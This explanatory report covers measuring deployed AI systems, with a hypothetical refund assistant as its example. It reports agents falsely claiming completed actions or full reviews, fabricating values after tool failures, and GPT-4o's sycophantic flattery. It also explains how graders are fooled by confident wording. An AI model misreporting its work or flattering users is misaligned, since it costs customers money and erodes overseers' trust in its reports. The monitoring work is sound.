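# Performance Indicators for Deployed AI: Measuring Alignment, Drift and Interpretability Coverage, and Checking That the Measures Track Harm

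## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what it does in real use after its release. Developers commonly test a model before release, but in controlled settings, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three purposes for monitoring: checking that the system works as expected in real conditions, catching unforeseen outputs, and finding the side effects of using the system in a new setting.

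Monitoring deployed systems is older than language models. By 2008 software developers were converging on automated checks throughout a program's life, under the name DevOps, and machine-learning teams later built their own version, MLOps. Those methods suit a system with a narrow output, such as a fraud classifier, which gives one of two answers, and the bank often learns later which was right. A language model writes free text and may act through other software, so its operator must first decide which behaviours to count and how to recognise them. The operator then tracks a few indicators, which are numbers followed over time because they should reflect a harm or a goal. Some indicators describe behaviour, others change, and others how much of the model's inner workings the staff can inspect.

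### The running example

An imaginary retailer uses a language model with access to its order and payment software as a customer-service assistant. The assistant handles 1 million conversations a week. In about 0.1% of them, or 1,000, it claims to have done something it has not done, telling the customer that a refund is on its way when the payment system shows no refund. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

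The harm is what happens to the customer afterwards, such as lost money, a missed deadline or hours on the telephone. Refund and complaint records show some of it, but a customer may not complain about missing money until weeks later, and customers who never check their card statements won't know to complain.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found the same failure in 9,876 runs from a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers, in which a program checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those, the agent claimed success in its closing message, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. That is 6.2% of all runs, but the figure does not carry over to live services, because their tasks and mix of models differ from the benchmark's. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, which left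 361 failures ambiguous. In a sample of 200 failures that this method had classified, human readers agreed with it 91.5% of the time.

An agent may also act on its own false report. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a payment button, reported a confirmation window that never appeared, and then created calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen.

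Counting false completion reports requires an exact definition. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting them, uses two yes-or-no judgments. φ_exec is 1 if the record of the agent's steps supports the conclusion that it completed the task, and φ_report is 1 if the agent's final report claims or strongly implies completion. A false completion report is a case where φ_report = 1 and φ_exec = 0. Neither judgment requires deciding whether the model meant to deceive.

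The result still depends on which record the agent's report is compared with. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares the report with evidence in the agent's own context, while Advani's benchmark compares it with the database. Suppose the payment software returns "success" and the refund then fails at the bank. Checking against the database would count the assistant's claim of a completed refund as false, but checking against its context would not. The retailer's customer is missing the money either way, so the running example uses the company's records and counts a conversation if the assistant claims a completed action that those records do not contain.

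Developers already track false claims of success in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success". They also asked coding agents to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs they either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

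False statements by customer-service software have already cost companies money. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline's chatbot had told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but no such policy existed. The chatbot had invented a rule rather than an action, but the customer relied on it in the same way. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* describes a less visible harm, in which a chatbot's statement about a disputed charge can lead the organisation to miss a dispute deadline.

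### What happens after release

Once the assistant is live, its operator no longer controls the inputs. A sale brings more returns, or a new product brings questions that no tester wrote. The system also changes. The model's supplier releases a new version, the retailer's staff edit the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes every conversation), or an engineer alters the payment software. Drift is any change after release in the inputs, the model, the surrounding system or the behaviour.

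Small changes to the prompt or to a tool's replies can greatly change how a model behaves. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply indicated that it had failed, and adding one sentence to the prompt cut dishonest answers by roughly a factor of ten. In the retailer's case, an engineer could therefore increase false refund claims by changing an error code, without changing the model.

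Real traffic shows similar movement. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's lifetime than between models. Williams and colleagues caution that system prompt updates confound this comparison. This difficulty is common in monitoring, because several things change at once and the indicator alone does not identify the cause.

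The operator also lacks prompt, reliable information about what went wrong. A label is a judgment of what was true in a given case, and practitioners call a trusted set of labels "ground truth". In online advertising, labels arrive almost at once, because a user either clicks or does not. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) explains that for many other applications labels are expensive, late and sometimes unreliable. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a further complication in medicine, where the system's recommendation may change the treatment and so the outcome that was to serve as the label. One response is to use substitute labels, as in a study by Coombs and colleagues that the review discusses. They had a language model extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compared these with an imaging system's output. The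 extraction can also be wrong, so the monitoring team has two systems to check.

The retailer's refund database supplies a fairly good label for claims about refunds, but it does not help when the assistant claims to have "passed this on to the team". Staff can read only a limited number of conversations. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) names strict labelling budgets and very low error rates as the central constraints on monitoring in production. If staff read 1,000 random conversations a week, they will find one false claim on average, and none in more than a third of weeks.

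### What a monitor can read

Most operators cannot read enough outputs themselves, so they use a grader, a language model that applies written criteria to label each output as showing a behaviour or not. Williams and colleagues used graders for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use. Each grader labelled the last reply in a conversation, and the behaviour rate was the share of replies labelled as showing that behaviour. Some rates are low enough to be stated per 100,000 replies. The rates describe only the graded traffic, which excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others.

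A rate of this sort often serves as an alignment proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. The rate of false refund claims is one such proxy. It measures one way the assistant departs from the retailer's intentions but leaves out others, such as rudeness or bad advice. It also does not measure harm directly, because a false claim that the assistant corrects two messages later may not harm the customer.

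Graders work from text, but two other sources of evidence are closer to how the model produced that text. One is the reasoning that many models write out before they reply, which a person or a second model can read for signs of trouble. The reasoning may contain no such signs even when something has gone wrong. Advani found that 79% of the failures of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason in this way, were false successes, the highest share of any model tested. In its reasoning, the model tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

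The other source is the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Engineers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to detect a property such as whether a reply reports an action that did not happen. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so the problem of ground truth applies here too. *MCAIR* applies monitoring of internal representations to false completion reports.

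### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

Graders and probes are both detectors, and both miss some true cases and flag some harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. The base rate is how common true cases are. Suppose the retailer has a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and runs it on one week of conversations.

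| | False claim | No false claim | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 false claims. It also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, which comes to 9,990 because there are so many of them. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%. If the retailer reported the flagged share as its rate of false claims without correcting for the detector's errors, it would report 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

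Advani's results show how much the base rate matters with a real detector. A simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged the most suspicious 10% of benchmark runs and caught 72% of the false successes, with a precision of 50%. False successes made up about 7% of the pool the test runs came from, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the runs in which the agent had succeeded. With the same sensitivity and specificity at the retailer's base rate of 0.1%, it would catch 720 false claims a week and raise about 54,000 false alarms, so precision would fall to 1.3%. This assumes the detector works as well on the retailer's conversations, but Advani found that performance dropped sharply when a classifier trained on airline tasks was used on retail tasks, or the reverse.

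Language-model graders did worse in the same test. At the same 10% flag rate, the best of the five caught 13% of false successes, apparently because the graders took confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. All five predate 2026 and newer ones may do better, but no grader can look up the refund if it reads only the conversation.

### What practitioners report: NIST AI 800-4

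The NIST report AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) gives the broadest account of how organisations cope with these problems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were small and by invitation, one with 33 federal staff and the other with 26 outside experts, and the third drew 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. (These counts add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of over 250 participants.) Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the 87 papers it reviewed into the same categories. The right-hand column below applies them to the retailer.

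| Category | Question | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of refund requests it completes |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed calls to the payment software |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality? | Whether customers understand what it did |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain refunds by trickery |
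| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether disputes reach staff in time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers lose more |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. In the running example, a false refund claim is a failure of both function and quality, yet their report puts the detection of deceptive behaviour under security. If a company assigns each category to a different team, there could be no team responsible for measuring false refund claims.

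The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are still "nascent". Participants lacked trusted standards to monitor against. For functionality, the category closest to the refund problem, they had trouble establishing a baseline and deciding how large a departure from it should trigger action. They also lacked good ground-truth data and found drift hard to detect. Suppliers released new versions and features faster than customers could work out how to monitor them.

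Several participants were unsure what to measure. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Others raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people use it as a target, and the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get. Relying on complaint records would be an obvious example of the streetlight effect. One participant warned that customers tend to ignore automated feedback requests, or that only the unhappy ones respond.

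Participants also described uncertainty about what should happen after an alarm and who is responsible for fixing the problem. NIST has since outlined plans for recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction in slides for a workshop on incident response. The plans focus on harm to national security and public safety rather than everyday harms such as an unpaid refund.

The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. Rao and colleagues describe its main contribution as documenting challenges and the views of experts. The quotations come from notes rather than recordings, the literature review stops at June 2025, and the team did not test any metric. A retailer can learn from the report that other organisations also lack baselines and labels, but it has no data on whether a falling rate of false claims means more customers receive their refunds.

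## Choosing an indicator for a named harm

An operator who is unsure what to monitor, as several of the practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted were, can start from a harm and work towards a number, in five steps:

1. Name the harm and the people who bear it.
2. Describe the path from the model's behaviour to the harm.
3. Choose an event on that path that staff or software can count.
4. Fix the unit (what counts as one case) and the population (the cases among which the operator counts).
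5. Write down in advance what result would show that the indicator is wrong.

These steps combine practices from several fields. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors interview questions for deployers, about how they determine whom the system benefits and harms, and for developers, about how they chose their metrics. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends breaking the path to a harm into separate, measurable steps, as engineers do for nuclear plants and aircraft. The fifth step resembles a practice in vehicle safety, where engineers tie each indicator to a claim that the indicator can prove false.

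### From a failed refund to missing money

Suppose that 5,000 of the retailer's refund attempts fail in a typical week. The assistant admits the failure in 4,000 of these conversations and claims success in the other 1,000. Staff or software later repair half of the 1,000 cases, so 500 customers still lack their money after 14 days, and 100 of them complain. (The 1,000 false claims come from the running example, and the other figures are further assumptions.)

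Any of these counts could serve as an indicator. Failed attempts appear in the software logs within seconds, but their number would stay the same if the assistant began to claim success in all 5,000 cases. Complaints are much more directly tied to the loss, but they arrive weeks late and come from only a fifth of the customers who lost money. False claims are a reasonable compromise because the retailer can count them the next day, they depend on what the assistant does, and in this example half of them lead to a customer losing money.

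The choice of population also changes the result. If 50,000 of the 1 million weekly conversations include a refund request, 1,000 false claims are 0.1% of all conversations but 2% of those with a request. Suppose a sale doubles the refund requests to 100,000 and the false claims to 2,000, while the total stays at 1 million. The rate among all conversations doubles to 0.2% because twice as many customers are at risk, but the rate among refund requests stays at 2% because the assistant behaves as it did before. The retailer needs the rate among all conversations to judge the scale of the harm, and the rate among refund requests to judge the assistant's behavior.

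The full specification fits on one page:

| Item | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Harm | A customer goes without a refund after the assistant said it was on its way |
| Who bears it | The customer, especially one who does not check card statements |
| Path | The refund fails; the assistant claims success; the customer stops asking; the money is still missing after 14 days |
| Event | The assistant claims a completed refund, but 24 hours later the payment records show no valid refund created before the conversation ended |
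| Method | A grader finds the claims, and software looks up each one in the payment records |
| Unit | One conversation, however many false claims it contains |
| Population | All conversations that week, in every language and channel; a second rate covers only those with a refund request |
| Harm count for comparison | Customers who spoke to the assistant, whose returned goods reached the warehouse, and who have no refund 14 days later |
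| What would show it wrong | Over a quarter, the indicator or the harm count changes by 25% or more and the other does not follow; or staff read 100 false claims from the harm count and find that the indicator missed more than 20 |
| When to review it | Every quarter, and after any change to the model, prompt or payment software |

If the event were defined only by whether a refund existed after 24 hours, a correction by staff would hide the assistant's false claim. The word "valid" lets the indicator catch a refund that the bank rejects within a day. The indicator would miss a later rejection, but the harm count should include it. The harm count uses warehouse and payment records, so it doesn't share the grader's errors or depend on customers complaining.

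The limits of 25% and 20 in 100 are the retailer's own choices. Staff should set them before they see any results, because afterwards they could find a plausible excuse for almost any mismatch. Reviewing the specification after each change follows *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which recommends new baselines and alert thresholds at set intervals and after events such as model updates.

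### Construct validity and its parts

A construct is the property a measure should capture, such as honesty or coding skill, and construct validity is how well the measure captures it. *Position* (2025), which treats evaluating generative AI as a social-science measurement problem, separates a broad "background concept" from the explicit definition researchers adopt and from the instrument they build. For the retailer, the background concept is honesty about completed actions, the definition is a false refund claim, and the instrument is the grader with its database lookup. The retailer can go wrong by choosing too narrow a definition or by building an instrument that does not match it.

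Researchers divide construct validity in slightly different ways, but four parts recur.

**Content validity** is the extent to which an evaluation covers the whole construct rather than only a subset that is easy to measure (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). The retailer's indicator covers the assistant's claims about refunds but not its claims about cancelled orders or passed-on messages. It therefore has good content validity as a measure of false refund claims but poor content validity as a measure of honesty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in trials of AI tools, where the outcomes may cover only the part of the work that the tool makes easier.

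**Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether, among 56 AI benchmarks, those that claim to measure similar concepts correlate. The retailer could compare its weekly rate with the rate staff find by reading a random sample. Agreement between two graders would be weaker evidence, because the same confident wording might lead both to make the same mistake.

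A measure has **discriminant validity** when it does not correlate strongly with measures of different things. A model's general ability may raise its scores on many benchmarks, whatever each is meant to measure, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* acknowledges that its discriminant analysis does not account for this. Fluent or long answers can also earn higher scores without being better. Advani's graders, for instance, may have been measuring confident tone as much as success.

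An indicator has **predictive validity** if it can forecast a later outcome that matters. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) correlated two indicators of how well organisations control their AI agents with the rate of incidents one month later, in a scenario without governance measures. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlations were about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation and 0.42 to 0.43 for a small one. For a large organisation they were about −0.47, apparently because incidents levelled off while the indicators kept rising. A warning threshold that suits one organisation could therefore mislead another.

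Testing a forecast requires a trustworthy measure of the outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews evidence on properties such as situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. It leaves out criterion validity, which compares a measure with an outside standard and includes predictive validity, because those properties have no established standard. The retailer has an easier task because it can find out whether a customer received the money.

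### Comparing the candidates

The retailer could also track indicators that it already has or that a supplier offers. The table compares seven kinds.

| Indicator | What the retailer would count | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | Thumbs-up ratings as a share of all ratings | Same day | Customers like hearing that a refund is coming, whether or not it is |
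| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the assistant declines | Same day | A fall may mean more real help or more false promises |
| Graded misbehaviour rate | Share of conversations that a grader labels as containing a false claim | Within a day | When true cases are rare, most of the grader's flags may be wrong |
| Input drift | Change in the topics or wording of customers' messages | Same day, sometimes before behaviour changes | New inputs may be harmless, and a software fault can cause harm with familiar inputs |
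| Monitor alarms | Flags from a probe or from a model that reads the assistant's reasoning | During the conversation | A change in the alarm threshold changes the count, and few alarms may mean many misses |
| Interpretability coverage | Share of traffic, or of another named total, that the tools reach | Whenever the tools run | Staff may be able to inspect more without the assistant behaving any better |
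| Incident counts | Confirmed cases of missing money | Days to weeks later | The count depends on who notices and reports |

Of the seven, only incident counts measure harm that has already happened. Safety engineers call such counts lagging indicators and call early signals leading indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post about a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, gives an example of each. The number of pedestrians that one sensor channel fails to detect is leading, and the number of collisions on the road is lagging.

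An operator needs both kinds. If the retailer waits for confirmed losses, it will discover a fault only after customers have gone without their money. If it relies on early signals alone, it won't know whether they are related to losses. Near misses are also useful because they are more common than losses and closer to them than most early signals. The retailer's near misses are the 500 false claims a week that staff or software repair in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight (2026), lists near-miss reports, incident reports and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the system among the signals that a hospital should review.

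Incident counts can also mislead because reporting is uneven. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on voluntary reports. A rising count may therefore reflect more harm or more reporting. This is why the retailer's harm count starts from warehouse records instead of complaints.

### When approval went up: GPT-4o in April 2025

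A ChatGPT update shows what can happen when a company has many favourable indicators but none for the behaviour that goes wrong. OpenAI released the update to its GPT-4o model between 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

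Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new version. It judged these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model.

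Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its managers had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and they launched the model, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

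For two days after the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and it committed to blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. Neither account gives a rate of sycophantic replies before, during or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much the behaviour increased or whether the rollback returned it to its earlier level.

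The episode illustrates Goodhart's law, since user approval became a target as well as a measure. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which made the model more likely to write replies users would approve of. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests also included approval ratings. A model trained to win approval could score well on those tests by being agreeable, so the ratings were no longer an independent check on its training.

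The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI called it an early assessment, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and neither account reports an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The gap in the tests is better established, because OpenAI acknowledges that it had no release evaluation for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. This omission is a failure of content validity. It also fits the streetlight effect, since user ratings are easy to collect, while a test for sycophancy requires someone to define the behaviour and write criteria for it.

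The retailer could make a similar mistake without retraining the model. Suppose a manager tells staff to halve the number of false refund claims, and the staff edit the prompt. In 600 of the 1,000 cases, the assistant now says "your refund should arrive soon" instead of "I have issued your refund". The new sentence doesn't claim that a refund was issued, so the indicator falls by 60%, to 400. Customers take it to mean much the same thing and stop asking, and about 500 a week still lack their money after 14 days. Under the specification, a fall of this size with no change in the harm count shows that the indicator is wrong.

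### What safety frameworks and the law require

Of the three frameworks here, UL 4600, the autonomous-vehicle standard, defines an indicator most exactly. Its definition builds on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in that argument. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers must revise the argument. Smooth cornering is an ordinary performance indicator, because it makes passengers comfortable but may be unrelated to crashes. To meet this definition, the retailer's specification would need a claim and a threshold, such as "no more than 1,500 conversations a week contain a false refund claim".

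Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. They propose "meta-SPIs" to watch for this, including one that detects when the whole system suffers a loss but no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. UL 4600 does not accept reliance on lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends comparing the forecasts of leading indicators with later results and recalibrating them. The standard gives many examples of indicators, but Ratiu and colleagues observe that it often doesn't state how each one contributes to safety. Manufacturers must gather that evidence themselves. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), covers vehicles and other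 products that operate without human supervision, so a retailer can borrow the method but cannot use the standard as a ready-made list.

Frontier-AI risk management, which deals with severe harms from the most capable models, uses two kinds of indicator. In the framework of Campos and colleagues, a key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for a risk, such as a model's performance on a hacking task. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed, and then pairs the thresholds so that if the KRI reaches a given level, the KCI must reach a matching one.

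The refund example allows an exact calculation. Let *R* be the number of false claims a week, *c* the share that staff or software repair in time, and *T* the number of customers a week that the retailer will tolerate leaving without their money. If every unrepaired claim costs a customer money, the retailer needs

*R*(1 − *c*) ≤ *T*, which gives *c* ≥ 1 − *T*/*R*.

If the retailer's tolerance is 250 customers and there are 1,000 false claims, staff must repair at least 75% of the claims. They currently repair 50%, so the retailer exceeds its tolerance. If false claims rise to 2,000, the required share rises to 87.5%.

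Developers of frontier models rarely have such figures, because the harms they fear are rare or have never happened. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts questions such as which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls benchmarks the main KRIs currently suited to this work. It selects them for their relevance to the risk, acceptance by researchers and ability to distinguish between systems. These criteria are sensible, but a benchmark can meet all three even if nobody has compared its scores with real harm.

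Companies' published policies are even less specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The criteria came from a framework by Campos and colleagues, who also work at SaferAI. The scores therefore measure how far companies' written commitments depart from SaferAI's standard, rather than what companies do in practice.

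Article 72 of the EU AI Act is law rather than guidance, but it is the least specific about measurement. The text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write a monitoring plan, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. It does not name any metrics or set a test for whether a metric tracks harm. The original *Article 72* required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. An amending law of July 2026 replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that providers still need a monitoring system and a plan.

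It is not entirely clear when the monitoring duty in Article 72 starts to apply. The amending law, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The law does not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring duty as applicable to certain Annex I systems since 2 August 2026. But until the postponed rules and requirements take effect, a provider has little to monitor compliance against.

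The retailer probably falls outside Article 72. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the Annex III uses, and an assistant that handles shop refunds does not obviously fit any of these.

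## Estimating how often a deployed model misbehaves

The retailer's staff cannot read a million conversations a week, so they estimate the rate of misbehaviour from a sample. Software draws the sample at random, and staff record which conversations it excludes. A grader labels the sample, people check some of the labels, and an analyst uses their findings to correct the estimated rate and calculate an interval around it. When a behaviour is as rare as a false refund claim, the grader's errors usually distort the estimate far more than random sampling error does.

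### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The retailer should draw from the whole week and from every language and channel, because a sample taken on Monday morning would miss a payment fault on Saturday. If it draws 100,000 of the million conversations and the true rate is 0.1%, the sample should contain about 100 false refund claims, and the count would fall between roughly 80 and 120 in 95% of weeks. A sample of 10,000 should contain about ten, with a 95% range of 4 to 17.

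Complaints are an unreliable measure of the misbehavior rate. The retailer's 100 complaints a week would give an estimate of 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. Multiplying by ten would correct the estimate only while the share of affected customers who complain stays the same.

User ratings can be higher where the risk of harm is greater. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their own values, probably because regret is one of the signs of such cases.

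Cases that a company has already flagged over-represent misbehavior. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" from difficult examples in real traffic, and warns in its GPT-5.5 Instant system card that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Flagged cases also leave out everything that the flagging system missed.

Even a random sample represents only the traffic it came from. Suppose the retailer must exclude 20% of conversations because customers deleted them or declined to share them. If the rate is 0.1% in the remaining conversations and 0.3% in the excluded ones, the overall rate is 0.14%. Staff cannot learn the overall rate from the sample, so they should publish the size of each exclusion beside the rate they measured.

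Privacy rules cause some of these exclusions and also limit who may read conversations. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, automated classifiers processed the main sample, and nobody read the raw conversations. The researchers checked the classifiers on user-rated conversations, which may contain more problems than ordinary ones. They also used rated conversations to study changes over a year, because Anthropic keeps other conversations for only a limited time. They could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it.

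Another approach is to remove identifying details from user traffic before estimating the rate, as OpenAI did when it estimated rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5. The retailer would have to look up the refunds before removing order numbers, because without those numbers nobody could tell which claims are false. It should store only the yes-or-no result of each lookup and then remove the identifying details.

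### Correcting for the grader's errors

An analyst who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. Let θ be the true rate, *p* the flagged rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The grader flags a share *Se* of the true cases and a share 1 − *Sp* of the harmless ones, so

*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

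*p* = θ(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*),

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmless cases as often as harmful ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and requires *J* to differ from zero, because a grader that can't tell the cases apart provides no information about the rate.

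Suppose the retailer has a better detector than the one described earlier, with the same 90% sensitivity but 99.5% specificity. In the sample of 100,000, it flags 90 of the 100 false claims and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. The flagged rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about 15% of the flags are correct. With the correct sensitivity and specificity, the formula recovers the true rate. The next table shows what happens when the retailer is slightly wrong about the specificity.

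| Specificity the retailer assumes | Calculation | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---:|
| 99.4% | (0.005895 − 0.006) / 0.894 | −0.01% |
| 99.5% (correct) | (0.005895 − 0.005) / 0.895 | 0.10% |
| 99.6% | (0.005895 − 0.004) / 0.896 | 0.21% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. The formula subtracts the expected false alarms from the flags. Because false alarms make up 85% of the flags here, a small error in their expected number is as large as the remainder. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate, and that a negative prevalence is meaningless.

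Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which biases the results upward. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found in simulations that the corrected estimate was too high when the disease was rare and specificity was 95% or lower, largely because of this replacement. A retailer that averages its weekly estimates should therefore include the negative ones unchanged.

The retailer learns the grader's specificity by having people label a calibration set, a group of conversations that the grader has also labelled. If the set contains *m*₀ harmless conversations and *m*₁ false claims, and the grader labels *n* conversations in the main sample, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

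[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

With 1,000 harmless conversations and 100 false claims in the calibration set, the 95% interval is 0.1% plus or minus 0.49 percentage points. Since the rate can't be negative, the retailer can say only that it lies between 0 and 0.59%. Almost 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so grading more conversations outside the calibration set would hardly help. Even with 20,000 harmless conversations in the calibration set, the interval is 0 to 0.22%.

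Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labelling budget according to which kind of error adds more uncertainty. For the retailer, nearly all of the budget should go to labelling harmless conversations. The interval may also be too narrow. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* found that, at a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 99%, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in only 90% or 91% of simulations in some settings.

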